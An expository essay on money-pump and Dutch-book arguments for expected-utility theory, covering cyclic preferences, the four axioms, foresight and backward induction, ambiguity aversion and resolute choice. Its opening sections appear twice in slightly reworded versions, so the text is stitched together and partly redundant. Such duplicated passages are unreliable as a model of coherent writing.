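# Money pumps and stability: can an exploitable agent last, and can its inconsistency be useful?

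## What is a money pump, and what would make exploitability unstable?

A money pump is a sequence of offers, each acceptable to an agent when it is made, that together leave the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal, a computer program or anything else that makes choices. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational, and in particular that a rational agent ranks its options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values their possible outcomes. They often add a prediction that agents open to such trades will lose their resources, be replaced or repair themselves, so that only expected-utility maximisers remain in the long run. This prediction needs substantial support beyond the argument about rationality.

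The simplest pump uses three options. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a fee of 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units of money. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and collects the fee each time.

| Trades made | Option held | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 1 | C | 99 |
| 2 | B | 98 |
| 3 | A | 97 |
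| 30 | A | 70 |

After three trades the agent has A back and is 3 units poorer. After thirty trades it has completed ten cycles and is 30 units poorer. If nothing stops the trading, the hundredth trade leaves it with C and no money. The trader has risked nothing, since it gets back the options it hands over.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the money-pump example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" came ten years later. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts for a candidate, offering a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If he pays $20 for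 each swap, after three swaps he has paid $60 and holds the contract he started with.

Ordinary habits of comparison can produce cyclic preferences. One of Gustafsson's cases is a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and who takes the less sugary cup whenever two cups taste the same. She prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Judging options on several criteria and going with the majority can also produce a cycle. If the first criterion ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

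A money pump also needs an agent that is willing to pay. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by enough to give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get X instead. The payment need not be money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the problem with the cycle is that it leads the agent into a dominated strategy, a plan that does worse by the agent's own preferences than another available plan, whatever happens.

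### The axioms behind expected utility

Expected utility theory is about preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes: a lottery ticket is one, and so is the certainty of a cup of tea. An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y, and is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. According to the theory, there is a number for every outcome, its utility, such that the agent always ranks higher the prospect with the higher expected utility:

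EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that X yields outcome o₁, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

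An agent's preferences over prospects with finitely many outcomes fit this formula if they satisfy four axioms. The examples of violations here are Gustafsson's.

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no preference between an apple and an orange, but does not regard them as equal either, violates completeness and has a gap in her preferences. If she were indifferent, adding a penny to the apple would make her prefer it to the orange, but with a gap she still prefers neither.

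Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The three-option cycle violates this requirement. So does a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

Independence requires that an agent who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third prospect. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but would also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each, so this pair of preferences violates independence.

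Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it must prefer a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefer Y to the gamble when that chance is low enough. Suppose a person prefers two candy bars to one, and one to death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. That person's preferences violate continuity.

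A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfy a given list of axioms exactly when some numerical formula reproduces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with a modest one, which shows that if preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, numbers can be assigned that put the options in the agent's order. Order alone cannot settle choices under risk. If the walker's utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now be worth 4.4 and taking it 4. The stronger theorem, which covers choices under risk, goes back to a book that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, though later authors stated independence as a separate axiom. It uses lotteries to measure how far apart the options are in utility. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best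 and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

The agent need not calculate anything for the theorem to apply. An animal whose choices satisfy the axioms counts as an expected-utility maximiser even though it has no notion of utility. Nor does the theorem give anyone a reason to satisfy the axioms, which is where money pumps come in. Gustafsson claims compelling pumps against violations of the first three, and for continuity only an argument that is almost a pump, since there is at least one rule that violates continuity alone and that nobody can pump for a sure loss. (The three-trade pump above is the crudest of its kind. An agent that sees all the offers coming can stop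 in time, and it takes a better-built sequence to catch it.)

### Sure losses, and offers that nobody makes

A Dutch book, the counterpart of a money pump for beliefs, is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together lose money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, and a supplement of the same name gives a numerical example. An agent who is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The agent has then spent $1.02 on tickets that return exactly $1. Dutch books exist against any betting odds that break the laws of probability, but none exist against odds that obey them, at least when the number of bets is finite. Gustafsson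 treats Dutch books as money pumps for degrees of belief. The practical difference is that a bookmaker can sell both tickets at once, whereas a trader running a money pump needs the agent to move from one holding to the next.

In both cases the loss is sure, not merely expected. A gambler who pays $2 for a ticket worth $1 on average has an expected loss, but may still win a lot of money. Conversely, an agent can take only bets with a positive expected gain and still almost certainly go bankrupt. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that returns ten times the stake with a probability of 20% and otherwise returns nothing, so an investment doubles on average. An investor who values every pound equally would maximise expected wealth by putting everything in. If he does this ten times in a row, with a new startup each time, he goes bankrupt with a probability of about 0.9999999.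 He may satisfy all four axioms, and nobody has pumped him. Immunity to sure loss protects an agent against only one kind of misfortune, which may not be the kind that ruins most agents.

An agent is exploitable if some possible sequence of offers would pump it, and exploited if someone makes those offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why an exploitable agent might not be exploited. There may be no clever bookmaker around, the agent may be good at avoiding them, and it can always decline to bet. The incoherent agent would even be sure to gain if a bookmaker took the wrong side of every bet.

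Gustafsson accepts all this but considers it irrelevant. His argument does not assume that pumps are likely or that consistent preferences are useful. He thinks an agent's rationality should not depend on whom it happens to meet, so one possible pump is enough to show that it is irrational. The size of the loss does not matter to him either, since any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough. I see no reason to dispute this as a thesis about rationality.

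## What is a money pump, and what would make exploitability unstable?

A money pump is a sequence of offers, each acceptable to an agent when it is made, that leaves the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational, and in particular that a rational agent ranks its options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values their possible outcomes. A second argument often follows, which is that agents open to such trades will lose their resources, be replaced or repair themselves, so that in the long run only expected-utility maximisers remain. This second argument is a prediction, and it needs substantial support beyond what the first argument provides.

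The simplest money pump uses three options. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay a fee of 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and collects the fee each time.

| Trades made | Option held | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 1 | C | 99 |
| 2 | B | 98 |
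| 3 | A | 97 |
| 30 | A | 70 |

After three trades the agent has A back and is 3 units poorer. After thirty trades, or ten cycles, it is 30 units poorer, and if nothing stops it, the hundredth trade leaves it with C and no money. The trader has risked nothing, because the same three options just pass back and forth.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" came ten years later. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate goes by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If he pays $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers,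 after three swaps he has paid $60 and holds the contract he started with.

Ordinary habits of comparison can produce cyclic preferences. One of Gustafsson's cases is a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and who takes the less sugary cup whenever two cups taste the same. She therefore prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Judging options on several criteria and going with the majority can also produce a cycle. If the first criterion ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

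The pump also needs an agent that will give something up to trade. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so getting X instead of Y is worth giving up at least a tiny amount of something, which need not be money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the cycle is a problem because it leads the agent into a dominated strategy, a plan that does worse by the agent's own preferences than another available plan, whatever happens.

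### The axioms behind expected utility

Expected utility theory is about preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes: a lottery ticket is one, and so is the certainty of a cup of tea. An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y, and is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. According to the theory, there is a number for every outcome, its utility, such that the agent always ranks higher the prospect with the higher expected utility:

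EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that X yields outcome o₁, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

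An agent's preferences over prospects with finitely many outcomes fit this formula if they satisfy four axioms. The examples of violations here are Gustafsson's.

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who prefers neither an apple nor an orange, but doesn't regard them as equal, has a gap in her preferences and violates completeness. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain when one option is slightly improved, so she may still not prefer an apple and a penny to the orange.

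Preferences are transitive if an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The three-option cycle violates transitivity. So do the preferences of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

Independence requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when both are mixed, with the same probability, with the same third prospect. A cautious person might prefer a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so these preferences violate independence.

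Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefer Y to the gamble when that chance is low enough. A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no chance of death, however small, for the second bar.

A representation theorem proves that preferences satisfy a given list of axioms exactly when some numerical formula reproduces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with a modest one, in which completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that a finite set of options can be numbered in the agent's order of preference. Order alone cannot settle choices under risk. If the walker's utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the order would be the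 same, but leaving the umbrella would now be worth 4.4 and taking it 4. The stronger theorem, which covers choices under risk, comes from a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, though only later authors stated independence as a separate axiom. It uses lotteries to measure how far apart the options are in the agent's preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

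The agent need not calculate anything for the theorem to apply. An animal whose choices satisfy the axioms counts as an expected-utility maximiser even though it has no notion of utility. Nor does the theorem give anyone a reason to satisfy the axioms, which is where money pumps come in. Gustafsson claims compelling pumps against violations of the first three, and for continuity only an argument that is almost a pump, since there is at least one rule that violates continuity alone and that nobody can pump for a sure loss. (The three-trade pump above is the crudest of its kind. An agent that sees all the offers coming can stop in time, and it takes a better-built sequence to catch it.)

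### Sure losses, and offers that nobody makes

A Dutch book is the counterpart of a money pump for beliefs, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together lose money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, and a supplement of the same name in the encyclopedia gives a numerical example. An agent is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. It will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1. Dutch books exist against any betting odds that break the laws of probability and, given some limits on which bets count, against no odds that obey them. Gustafsson treats Dutch books as money pumps for degrees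 of belief. The practical difference is that the bookmaker can sell both tickets at once, whereas the trader in a money pump needs the agent to move from one holding to the next.

In both cases the loss is sure, not just expected. A gambler who pays $2 for a ticket worth $1 on average has an expected loss, but may still end up rich. Conversely, an agent can be ruined by bets with an expected gain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that returns ten times the stake with a probability of 20% and otherwise returns nothing, so that on average an investment doubles. An investor who values every pound equally would put everything in. If he does so ten times in a row, with a new startup each time, he goes bankrupt with a probability of about 0.9999999. Yet he may satisfy all four axioms, and nobody has pumped him. An agent that is immune to sure loss can therefore still be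 ruined, and sure loss may not be what ruins most agents.

An agent is exploitable if some possible sequence of offers would pump it, and exploited if someone actually makes those offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an exploitable agent may never be exploited, because there may be no clever bookmakers around, the agent may be good at avoiding them, and it can always decline to bet. A bookmaker who took the wrong side of every bet would give the incoherent agent a sure gain.

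Gustafsson can grant all this, because his argument does not assume that money pumps are likely or that consistent preferences are useful. He holds that an agent's rationality should not depend on whom it happens to meet, so one possible pump is enough to show that the agent is irrational. The size of the loss does not matter either, as long as the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. This is a coherent thesis about rationality, but it does not predict whether exploitable agents last. Predicting that requires knowing how often they are offered such trades and how much they lose.

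### Four ways for exploitability to end

Exploitability is unstable if it does not last, and there are four quite different ways in which it might not.

The agent may lose its resources to rivals. If two traders start with equal wealth and earn equal returns, but an exploiter takes 1% of the first trader's wealth every period, the first trader holds about 27% of their combined wealth after 100 periods and less than 1% after 500. If the exploiter takes 1% only once, the first trader's share stays at 49.7%. So the drain has to be steady, and the rivals must have no comparable weakness. The drain must also reduce whatever keeps the agent in business. A money pump can extract anything the agent values, so an agent that gives up leisure to its exploiters may keep all its capital.

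The agent's designers, or the process that trains it, may replace it. A company that finds its purchasing software repeatedly buying back the same contract will presumably rewrite the software. This requires the loss to show up in something the designers measure. If no test or training task includes a cycle of offers, a version with cyclic preferences scores as well as one without.

The agent may learn to refuse the trades, which ends the exploitation even though its preferences are still inconsistent. After a round or two, it notices that it has A again but less money, and it turns the trader away. It may still prefer C to A and act on that preference whenever it doesn't expect a cycle.

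Or the agent may revise its own preferences, for instance by dropping its preference for C over A and ranking A first, B second and C third. Gustafsson argues that this supports his position, because if an agent has to give up its preferences to escape the pump, something was wrong with them. He says the same about a finding he cites from Arkes and colleagues (2016), that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. In his view, people who revise their preferences have learned that lesson. But people may stop trading merely because they grow suspicious of the trader, so the finding does not show that they revised their preferences.

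These routes have different results. Under competition, individual agents don't change, but the exploitable ones come to own less. An agent that learns to refuse such trades can become hard to exploit without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. An agent that rewrites its preferences to remove one cycle may still violate independence, and will continue to do so until another loss or further reflection prompts another repair.

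### When exploitability is worth its price

An exploitable way of choosing may have something to be said for it. It may be quicker than the alternatives, or need less information, or simply be expensive to replace. A rough formula, which is this report's own bookkeeping and no result from the literature, sets the two sides against each other:

net advantage per period = gain from the procedure − (exploitative offers per period × loss per offer)

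The gain is how much more the procedure earns than the best available procedure without the weakness. Exploitability is tolerable when the net advantage is positive.

Suppose a procedure earns an agent an extra 0.5% per period but makes it lose 1% each time someone pumps it. If the agent is pumped once in ten periods, its net advantage is 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4% per period. Over 100 periods, with compounding, it ends up about 49% richer than a rival without the procedure. If it is pumped once in two periods, the gain and the losses cancel. If it is pumped every period, it falls behind by 0.5% per period. The break-even rate of pumping is the gain per period divided by the loss per pump.

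An exploitable procedure that brings no gain can also be worth keeping if fixing it would cost more than the pumps do. Suppose an agent can avoid pumps only by checking every new offer against every past one, which costs 0.3% per period. If skipping the checks loses it 1% once in ten periods, an average of 0.1% per period, the agent is better off skipping them.

Averages can mislead because a single loss can be large. Gustafsson constructs a pump in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 in one trade, provided its preferences stay the same when small sums are added to every option. An agent whose wealth grows at 0.5% per period needs about 139 periods to recover from losing half of it, and cannot recover from losing all of it.

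The rate of offers is the least dependable term in the formula, since a known weakness can attract exploiters. If one trader reaches the agent once in ten periods, five such traders raise the rate to once in two, which wipes out an advantage of 0.4% even though the agent hasn't changed. Gustafsson discusses Etchart's suggestion that, with free entry, competition among exploiters would lower the price of each swap. He correctly replies that the victims would still lose money, though how much they lose depends on whether the price falls faster than the number of offers rises. New exploiters would probably keep arriving as long as the takings cover the cost of finding the agent and working out its preferences. A weakness that is hard to spot, in an agent with little to take, might therefore go unexploited for a very long time.

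## Which preferences can be exploited when the agent sees the trades coming?

An agent that knows the trader's plan can stop the simple pump. It again prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds A and 100 units. It now knows that the trader will offer C, then B, then A, for a fee of 1 each as before, and will leave for good at the first refusal. The fees are too small to outweigh any of its preferences.

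The agent can use backward induction, predicting what it would do at the last choice it could face and using that prediction to decide the choice before it. At the third offer it would hold B and 98 units, and it would accept because it prefers A with 97. At the second offer it would hold C and 99. Accepting would lead to the third trade, so it would be choosing between C with 99 and A with 97. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to C with 99, while refusing leaves it with A and 100. It prefers C with 99, so it accepts the first trade and makes no more.

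This agent has paid 1 unit for something it prefers to what it had, which is an ordinary purchase. Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that an agent that correctly predicts its own choices stops before completing a round, however long the cycle, because it only starts trading if it prefers what it will end up with to what it has.

A trader who knows more than his customers can take money from anyone, including an expected-utility maximiser. A loss is therefore evidence that an agent's preferences are irrational only if the agent knew what was coming.

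### The persistent exploiter

The agent escaped because a refusal ended the trading. In Rabinowicz's version, the trader makes exactly three offers whether or not the agent refuses any, and he repeats a refused offer at the next stage. What the agent holds at the end then depends only on how many offers it accepts.

| Offers accepted | Final holding | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 1 | C | 99 |
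| 2 | B | 98 |
| 3 | A | 97 |

The agent prefers each row to the one directly above it. At the last offer, accepting moves it down one row, whichever row it is on, so it accepts. At the second offer, it knows it will accept the last one either way, so accepting still leaves it one row further down than refusing would, and it accepts. At the first offer, it knows it will accept both of the others, so accepting leads to three trades and A with 97, whereas refusing leads to two trades and B with 98. It prefers A to B, so it accepts, and pays 3 units to get back what it had. It would rather have kept A with 100, but that would require refusing all three offers, and it knows it would accept the later two.

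Rabinowicz proves by induction that this holds for any number of offers, provided the accumulated fees never outweigh a preference. Thirty offers would cost the agent 30 units, as much as they cost the agent with no foresight.

This reasoning has a weak spot. To rule out refusing the first offer, the agent must predict what it would do after refusing. But by its own theory, refusing would be a mistake, and an agent that has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. Gustafsson shows that if the agent expected the right pattern of mistakes, it would be correct to refuse the first offer. Rabinowicz thinks that in a short series of offers the agent could attribute a mistake or two to bad luck and still trust itself, which seems reasonable for three offers but less so for thirty.

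A pump that Gustafsson developed with Rabinowicz avoids the problem. The agent holds A and 100 units of money. The trader first offers to leave if the agent pays him 1 unit. If the agent refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, he offers C in exchange for A. Both exchanges are free, and the dealings end as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The agent would accept the last offer and take C. It foresees this, so at the second offer it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start it is therefore choosing between A with 99 units and B with 100, and it pays. It could have kept A and all its money by refusing all three offers.

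Here backward induction recommends a choice that ends the game at every step, so the argument does not depend on predicting what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose the agent could refuse both to pay and to take B without being irrational. It would then still be rational at the last offer and would take C, which would make refusing B a mistake after all. So a rational agent that had refused to pay would take B. Since it prefers A with 99 to B, refusing to pay would also have been a mistake. The same construction works for a cycle of any length.

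The agent pays the trader not to offer it things it wants. The trader hands over nothing, but he needs to have B and C in stock, or the agent has no reason to expect those offers.

### Does the loss prove irrationality?

Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable but doubts that this makes them irrational. He compares them to someone who has good reason to distrust her own future opinions. She fears that brainwashing may make her unduly sceptical of some statement by tomorrow. Today she thinks there is a 1/5 probability that her confidence in the statement will drop to 1/2, and that if it does, the statement will still be 3/4 likely to be true.

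A bookmaker sells her two tickets. One costs 1 and pays 5 if her confidence drops. The other costs 15, which she gets back if her confidence does not drop; otherwise, it pays 20 if the statement is true. Both prices are fair by her present opinions. If her confidence drops, the bookmaker buys the second ticket back for 10, which is fair by her new opinions.

If her confidence holds, she loses the 1 she paid for the first ticket. If it drops, she gains 4 on the first ticket and loses 5 on the second, so she is down 1 either way. She loses even if she foresees this, provided that the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today and adds a small reward to each bet. Yet her distrust of her future self is well founded, and Rabinowicz sees no reason to call it irrational just because it costs her money.

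Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, since an agent with cyclic preferences does not expect its preferences to get worse. He adds another example, in which a wife and husband jointly own property that either can trade. She prefers C to A and A to B, and he prefers B to C. Charging a fee each time, a trader gives her C for A, gives him B for C, and gives her A for B. The couple end up with what they started with, minus three fees, although neither has cyclic preferences and both knew exactly what was going on. They lack coordination. Rabinowicz thinks that coordination between one person's decisions at different times is also good to have, but is not rationally required.

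He may well be right, but the couple's bank balance falls as fast as that of a single person with a cycle.

### Independence: paying to avoid a good offer

Cyclic preferences are a rather blatant fault, but violations of independence are much easier to defend. Many people who have thought about their own violations want to keep them. Gustafsson's pump makes the cautious person from the earlier example pay a single fee. She prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but her preference reverses when each option is mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing.

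She holds a two-stage ticket. A draw gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin flip, and otherwise she gets nothing. The coin flip pays $3 million on heads and nothing on tails, so the ticket gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. The trader asks her for $100 now. If she refuses and then reaches the coin flip, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket.

She works backwards. At the coin flip she would take the million, because she prefers it to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, so refusing to pay gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Paying gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $100, which she prefers, so she pays. The table below compares her three plans, and each column has a probability of one in three.

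| Plan | No coin flip | Coin flip, heads | Coin flip, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 and keep the ticket | −$100 | $2,999,900 | −$100 |
| Refuse, then keep the coin flip | $0 | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| Refuse, then take the million | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Paying leaves her $100 worse off in every column than refusing and then keeping the coin flip. She could follow that plan instead, but she knows she would abandon it halfway. An expected-utility maximiser who preferred the million to the coin flip would also prefer the third row to the second, and would have no reason to pay.

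This pump works only if the agent prefers one option to another but has the opposite preference between the mixtures. The full axiom also forbids preferring one option to another while being indifferent between the mixtures. To exploit this milder violation, Gustafsson makes the preferred option slightly worse, by so little that the agent still prefers it. If the agent minds any worsening of a possible result, it now prefers the mixture with the other option, so the pump works again. This step assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so the defence of independence depends on the earlier axioms.

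The economist Maurice Allais gave the most famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for these preferences.

A coin toss decides which of the two less popular lotteries the agent will hold. On heads it gets the 11% chance of $1 million, and on tails the lottery with the 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, the trader will offer to swap that lottery for the one the agent prefers, charging, say, $200, and the agent would pay in either case. But the two swaps together don't change its overall chances. With or without them, before the toss it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent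 can therefore see before the toss that it will spend $200 without improving its chances, so it accepts when the trader offers to cancel the later swap for $100. It could have refused both offers and kept the original lottery for free.

### Continuity: a penny for every risk

The money pump argument for continuity is weaker. Suppose the person from earlier, who would not accept any chance of death for a second candy bar, has two bars and faces a one-in-a-million risk of sudden death. A trader offers to remove the risk for a penny, and she pays, as most people would. She also pays a penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, and would pay the same for any smaller risk above zero.

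In nearly every case, paying the penny changes nothing except that she ends up a penny poorer. But she has bought something she wanted, and Gustafsson accepts that this falls short of a sure loss. He gives an example of a rule that violates only continuity and that nobody can pump. It compares two prospects by their chances of the worst outcome, and by their chances of the next worst only if those are equal. To condemn such rules, he needs an extra principle, that a rational agent does not give up a fixed amount for a change arbitrarily close to no change. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind the other pumps.

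The reverse case looks more like exploitation. An agent that values some prize infinitely more than money will pay a fixed sum for any chance of it, however small, so the trader can make his risk of having to hand over the prize as small as he likes. The agent should also be willing to pay any finite sum, which Gustafsson calls fanatical. Both agents could plausibly ruin themselves, since there are many tiny risks and even more people selling tiny chances. But each purchase would give them something they value, so this would not be a money pump.

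### Ambiguity aversion

Some people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Offered $100 if a fair coin lands heads, or $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions is red, they choose the coin. They also prefer $100 on tails to $100 on black. No single probability for red explains both choices, because red and black would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two must add up to 1.

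Some earlier money pumps against ambiguity-averse agents required strong backward induction, which assumes that the agent will choose well even after mistakes. Others worked only on agents that ignored their own future choices. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, offer a simpler pump with weaker assumptions. They first show that an ambiguity-averse agent must face a kind of reversal in which it prefers one bet to another now but knows it would lose that preference after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer.

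The question is whether the coin and the ball match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, a ticket on heads and a ticket on red pay in the same circumstances, so the agent is indifferent between them. If they don't match, exactly one ticket pays, and the agent may or may not prefer the one on red.

Suppose the agent would prefer the red ticket to the heads ticket after hearing "no match". It would be indifferent between them after hearing "match", yet it prefers heads now. Suppose instead that it would rank heads at least as high as red after hearing "no match". Without a match, black comes up exactly when the coin lands heads, and tails exactly when the ball is red, so it would also rank the black ticket at least as high as the tails ticket. It would be indifferent between black and tails after hearing "match", yet it prefers tails now, so the reversal occurs with this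 pair instead.

The trader can charge for either reversal. Suppose the agent holds the heads ticket and would currently give up $5 to have it rather than the red ticket, but would prefer the red ticket if it learned that the coin and the ball did not match. The trader asks for $1 to leave it alone. If it refuses, he will tell it whether they match and then offer it the red ticket plus $1 for its heads ticket. It would accept that offer after either answer, so refusing to pay leads to the red ticket plus $1. Paying leaves it with the heads ticket less $1, which it prefers. It therefore pays, although it could have kept the heads ticket for free by refusing both the payment and the later trade. In effect it has paid to avoid the information and the offer that would have followed.

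Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive before and after it learns something, and that it does not change its mind about outcomes. They also assume that once it has learned a fact, payoffs in circumstances it has ruled out no longer affect its ranking of bets. If somebody has learned that the winning lottery number was 5 or 18, what a ticket would have paid on 7 should not matter. Finally, they assume that an agent that prefers one bet to another still prefers it when it comes with a small enough fee. This excludes agents that use ambiguity only to break ties. Elga and Gustafsson do not count these agents as ambiguity-averse, because they can behave in the same way as an expected-utility maximiser.

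They do not need the agent to trust itself after a mistake. Suppose refusing to pay were rational. The agent would then reach the later offer without having made a mistake, and it would swap. But that would leave it worse off than paying, so refusing was not rational. Agents that do not look ahead can be exploited too. In a variant of the pump, they give something up for the heads ticket, then trade the ticket away once they have heard the answer.

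The argument is convincing within these assumptions, which are mild. They exclude agents with gaps in their preferences, who need a different money pump. The argument demands more of the trader. He must know whether the coin and the ball match while the agent does not, and he must be able to reveal this without revealing anything else. That is easy to arrange in a thought experiment, but the argument doesn't settle how often it happens to ambiguity-averse investors, or whether they lose their wealth in markets for this or any other reason.

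### Keeping to a plan

In every money pump that exploits an agent with foresight, except the near-pump for continuity, the agent could have refused every offer and lost nothing. It pays because it does not expect to keep refusing. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposes resolute choice as a better policy, in which the agent adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it.

As Rabinowicz describes McClennen's proposal, a resolute agent looks at all the outcomes it could reach, picks one it considers worth choosing, and follows the path that leads there. Facing the three trades, it might plan to accept two and stop at B with 98 units. At the outset it prefers A with 97 to B with 98, so one would expect it to make the third trade too. McClennen answers that adopting the plan changes how the agent evaluates its options, so that when the third offer comes it prefers to stop. He defends the policy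 on practical grounds, arguing that a resolute agent does better than one that reasons backwards, as judged by the preferences both had at the start. But the agent can't form a plan if the cycle leaves it unable to settle on any of A, B and C as worth choosing.

Gustafsson replies that resoluteness fails to defend the preferences on any interpretation. If the agent follows the plan although it now prefers, all things considered, to leave it, then it is acting irrationally at that moment, because its preferences already take in everything it cares about. If the plan changes its preferences, then it has given up the ones that the pump was meant to discredit. If the plan makes it unable to deviate, as the ropes did for Odysseus, then it has used an option to bind itself that the original problem did not include.

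An extra option, such as the agent binding itself, can also take effort. If binding itself would take 2 units of effort and the trader wants 1 unit to go away, the agent does better to pay the trader.

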